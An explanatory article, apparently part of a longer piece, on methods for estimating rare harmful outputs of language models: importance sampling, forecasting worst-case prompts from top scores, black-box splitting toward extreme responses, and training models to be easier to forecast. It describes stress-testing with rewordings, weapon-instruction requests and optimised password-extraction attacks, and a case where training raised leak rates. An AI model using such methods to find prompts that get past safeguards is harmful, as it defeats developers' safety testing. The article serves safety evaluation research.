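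ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes an earlier study of the same task, which compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from a model's internal activity. The study tested them on outputs of a single word or word fragment. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, importance sampling did best in that study, but a newer method significantly outperforms it on full-length responses.

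A precise probability for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but users can also try several wordings when a request is refused.

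### Forecasting from the highest scores

Testers can't measure every prompt users might send, because wording varies so much. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one tested. Most of the team work at Anthropic.

They begin by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability p that it draws the harmful behaviour. They convert the probabilities to a scale on which the highest values tend to fall on a straight line:

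score = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a line that relates each score to the share of prompts above it:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts. In a simplified case, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the line assumes that it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. Even when every harmful request in a test fails, the forecast can therefore be that one will soon have a good chance of working.

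Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the true worst case. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

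Some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of 10, the rest must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Ten scores are few for fitting a line, so a different test set could give quite a different forecast.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because they could calculate it without sampling responses. A model can give the same help in other words, so this figure may be lower than the probability of any harmful response. Angell and colleagues present importance sampling as a way to get better probabilities for these forecasts.

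The worst prompt isn't the only quantity a developer may want. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all uses:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a million users each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance that at least one user gets a harmful response is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

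### Working towards severe failures step by step

Outside testers often have only a model's responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour from these alone by breaking one very small probability into several larger ones. It studies responses of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. These failures waste computing power but don't help anyone do harm.

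The method first turns random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small language model. It then keeps the tenth of the prompts with the most severe responses, makes small random changes to them, and keeps each change only if the response is still at least as severe as the cut-off. That produces a new set of prompts with worse responses, from which it again takes the worst tenth. The process continues until enough responses reach the target:

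estimated probability = 0.1 × 0.1 × … × share of the final set that reaches the target

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the worst tenth of 1,000 random prompts drew responses of at least 878 tokens. The next two cut-offs, each again keeping the worst tenth, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the responses in the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated chance that a random prompt draws a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one such response.

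The estimates for GPT-5.4 and ten open models ranged from about 0.1% to 100% when the researchers used the same small model to generate the prompts. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on every prompt they tried. But the results depended heavily on the prompts, and some estimates changed by a factor of almost 60 when the researchers used a different model's vocabulary to generate them. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had nearly the same rate of endless repetition on one set of prompts, but Nemotron's rate was seven times higher than Qwen's on another.

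Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate how often failures happen in real use. Strings of randomly chosen tokens are unlike most of what people type. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model's result reflects both the model and the filter.

In four comparisons, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling, but the comparisons covered only probabilities high enough to measure directly. The method also needs a severity score with many levels, because it has to identify responses that are worse than others but not yet at the target. A yes/no judge cannot identify these. On a harm scale, the method could miss a catastrophic response if no moderately harmful responses lead towards it.

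### Kinds of input that the test lacks

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, but even if they do, a small test may miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately clever attempts to get the password, but 0.32% contain text that a computer search has optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these optimised attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. The ten highest scores in the small test therefore usually come from the weaker attacks, and a line through them can be far too low.

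Schwarzer and Niekum found the same thing with real prompts. They took prompts labelled toxic from WildChat's logs and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

A better formula may not help, because a model's behaviour on common prompts may be unrelated to its behaviour on a rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

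A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. When the researchers trained a model without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They solved this by ignoring any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

In the password game, training with the safeguard reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary training to lower the risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the password far less likely to leak. On the WildChat prompts, where earlier attempts had ruined the model's replies, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

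The largest models Schwarzer and Niekum trained in this way had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their training also needs examples of the rare prompts, or at least of other prompts from the same source. The training can make a known kind of attack easier to forecast from a small test, but there's no evidence that it helps with an attack nobody has thought of.

The limit of 3 ÷ n is less precise than a forecast, but it requires no assumption about how the worst scores behave. If 1,000 prompts are a random sample of real use and none fails, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%, even if the model always fails on some rare kind of prompt that the sample missed. A forecast can support a much lower figure only if untested prompts follow the same pattern as the tested ones.

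Neither figure can be trusted if the tests left out part of real use. Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 English prompts and finds no failures, but 5% of its users write in another language, in which the model fails on 10% of prompts. The overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, which is above the upper limit of 0.3% calculated from the test. Testing another million English prompts could lower that limit to 0.0003%, but it would not reveal the problem.
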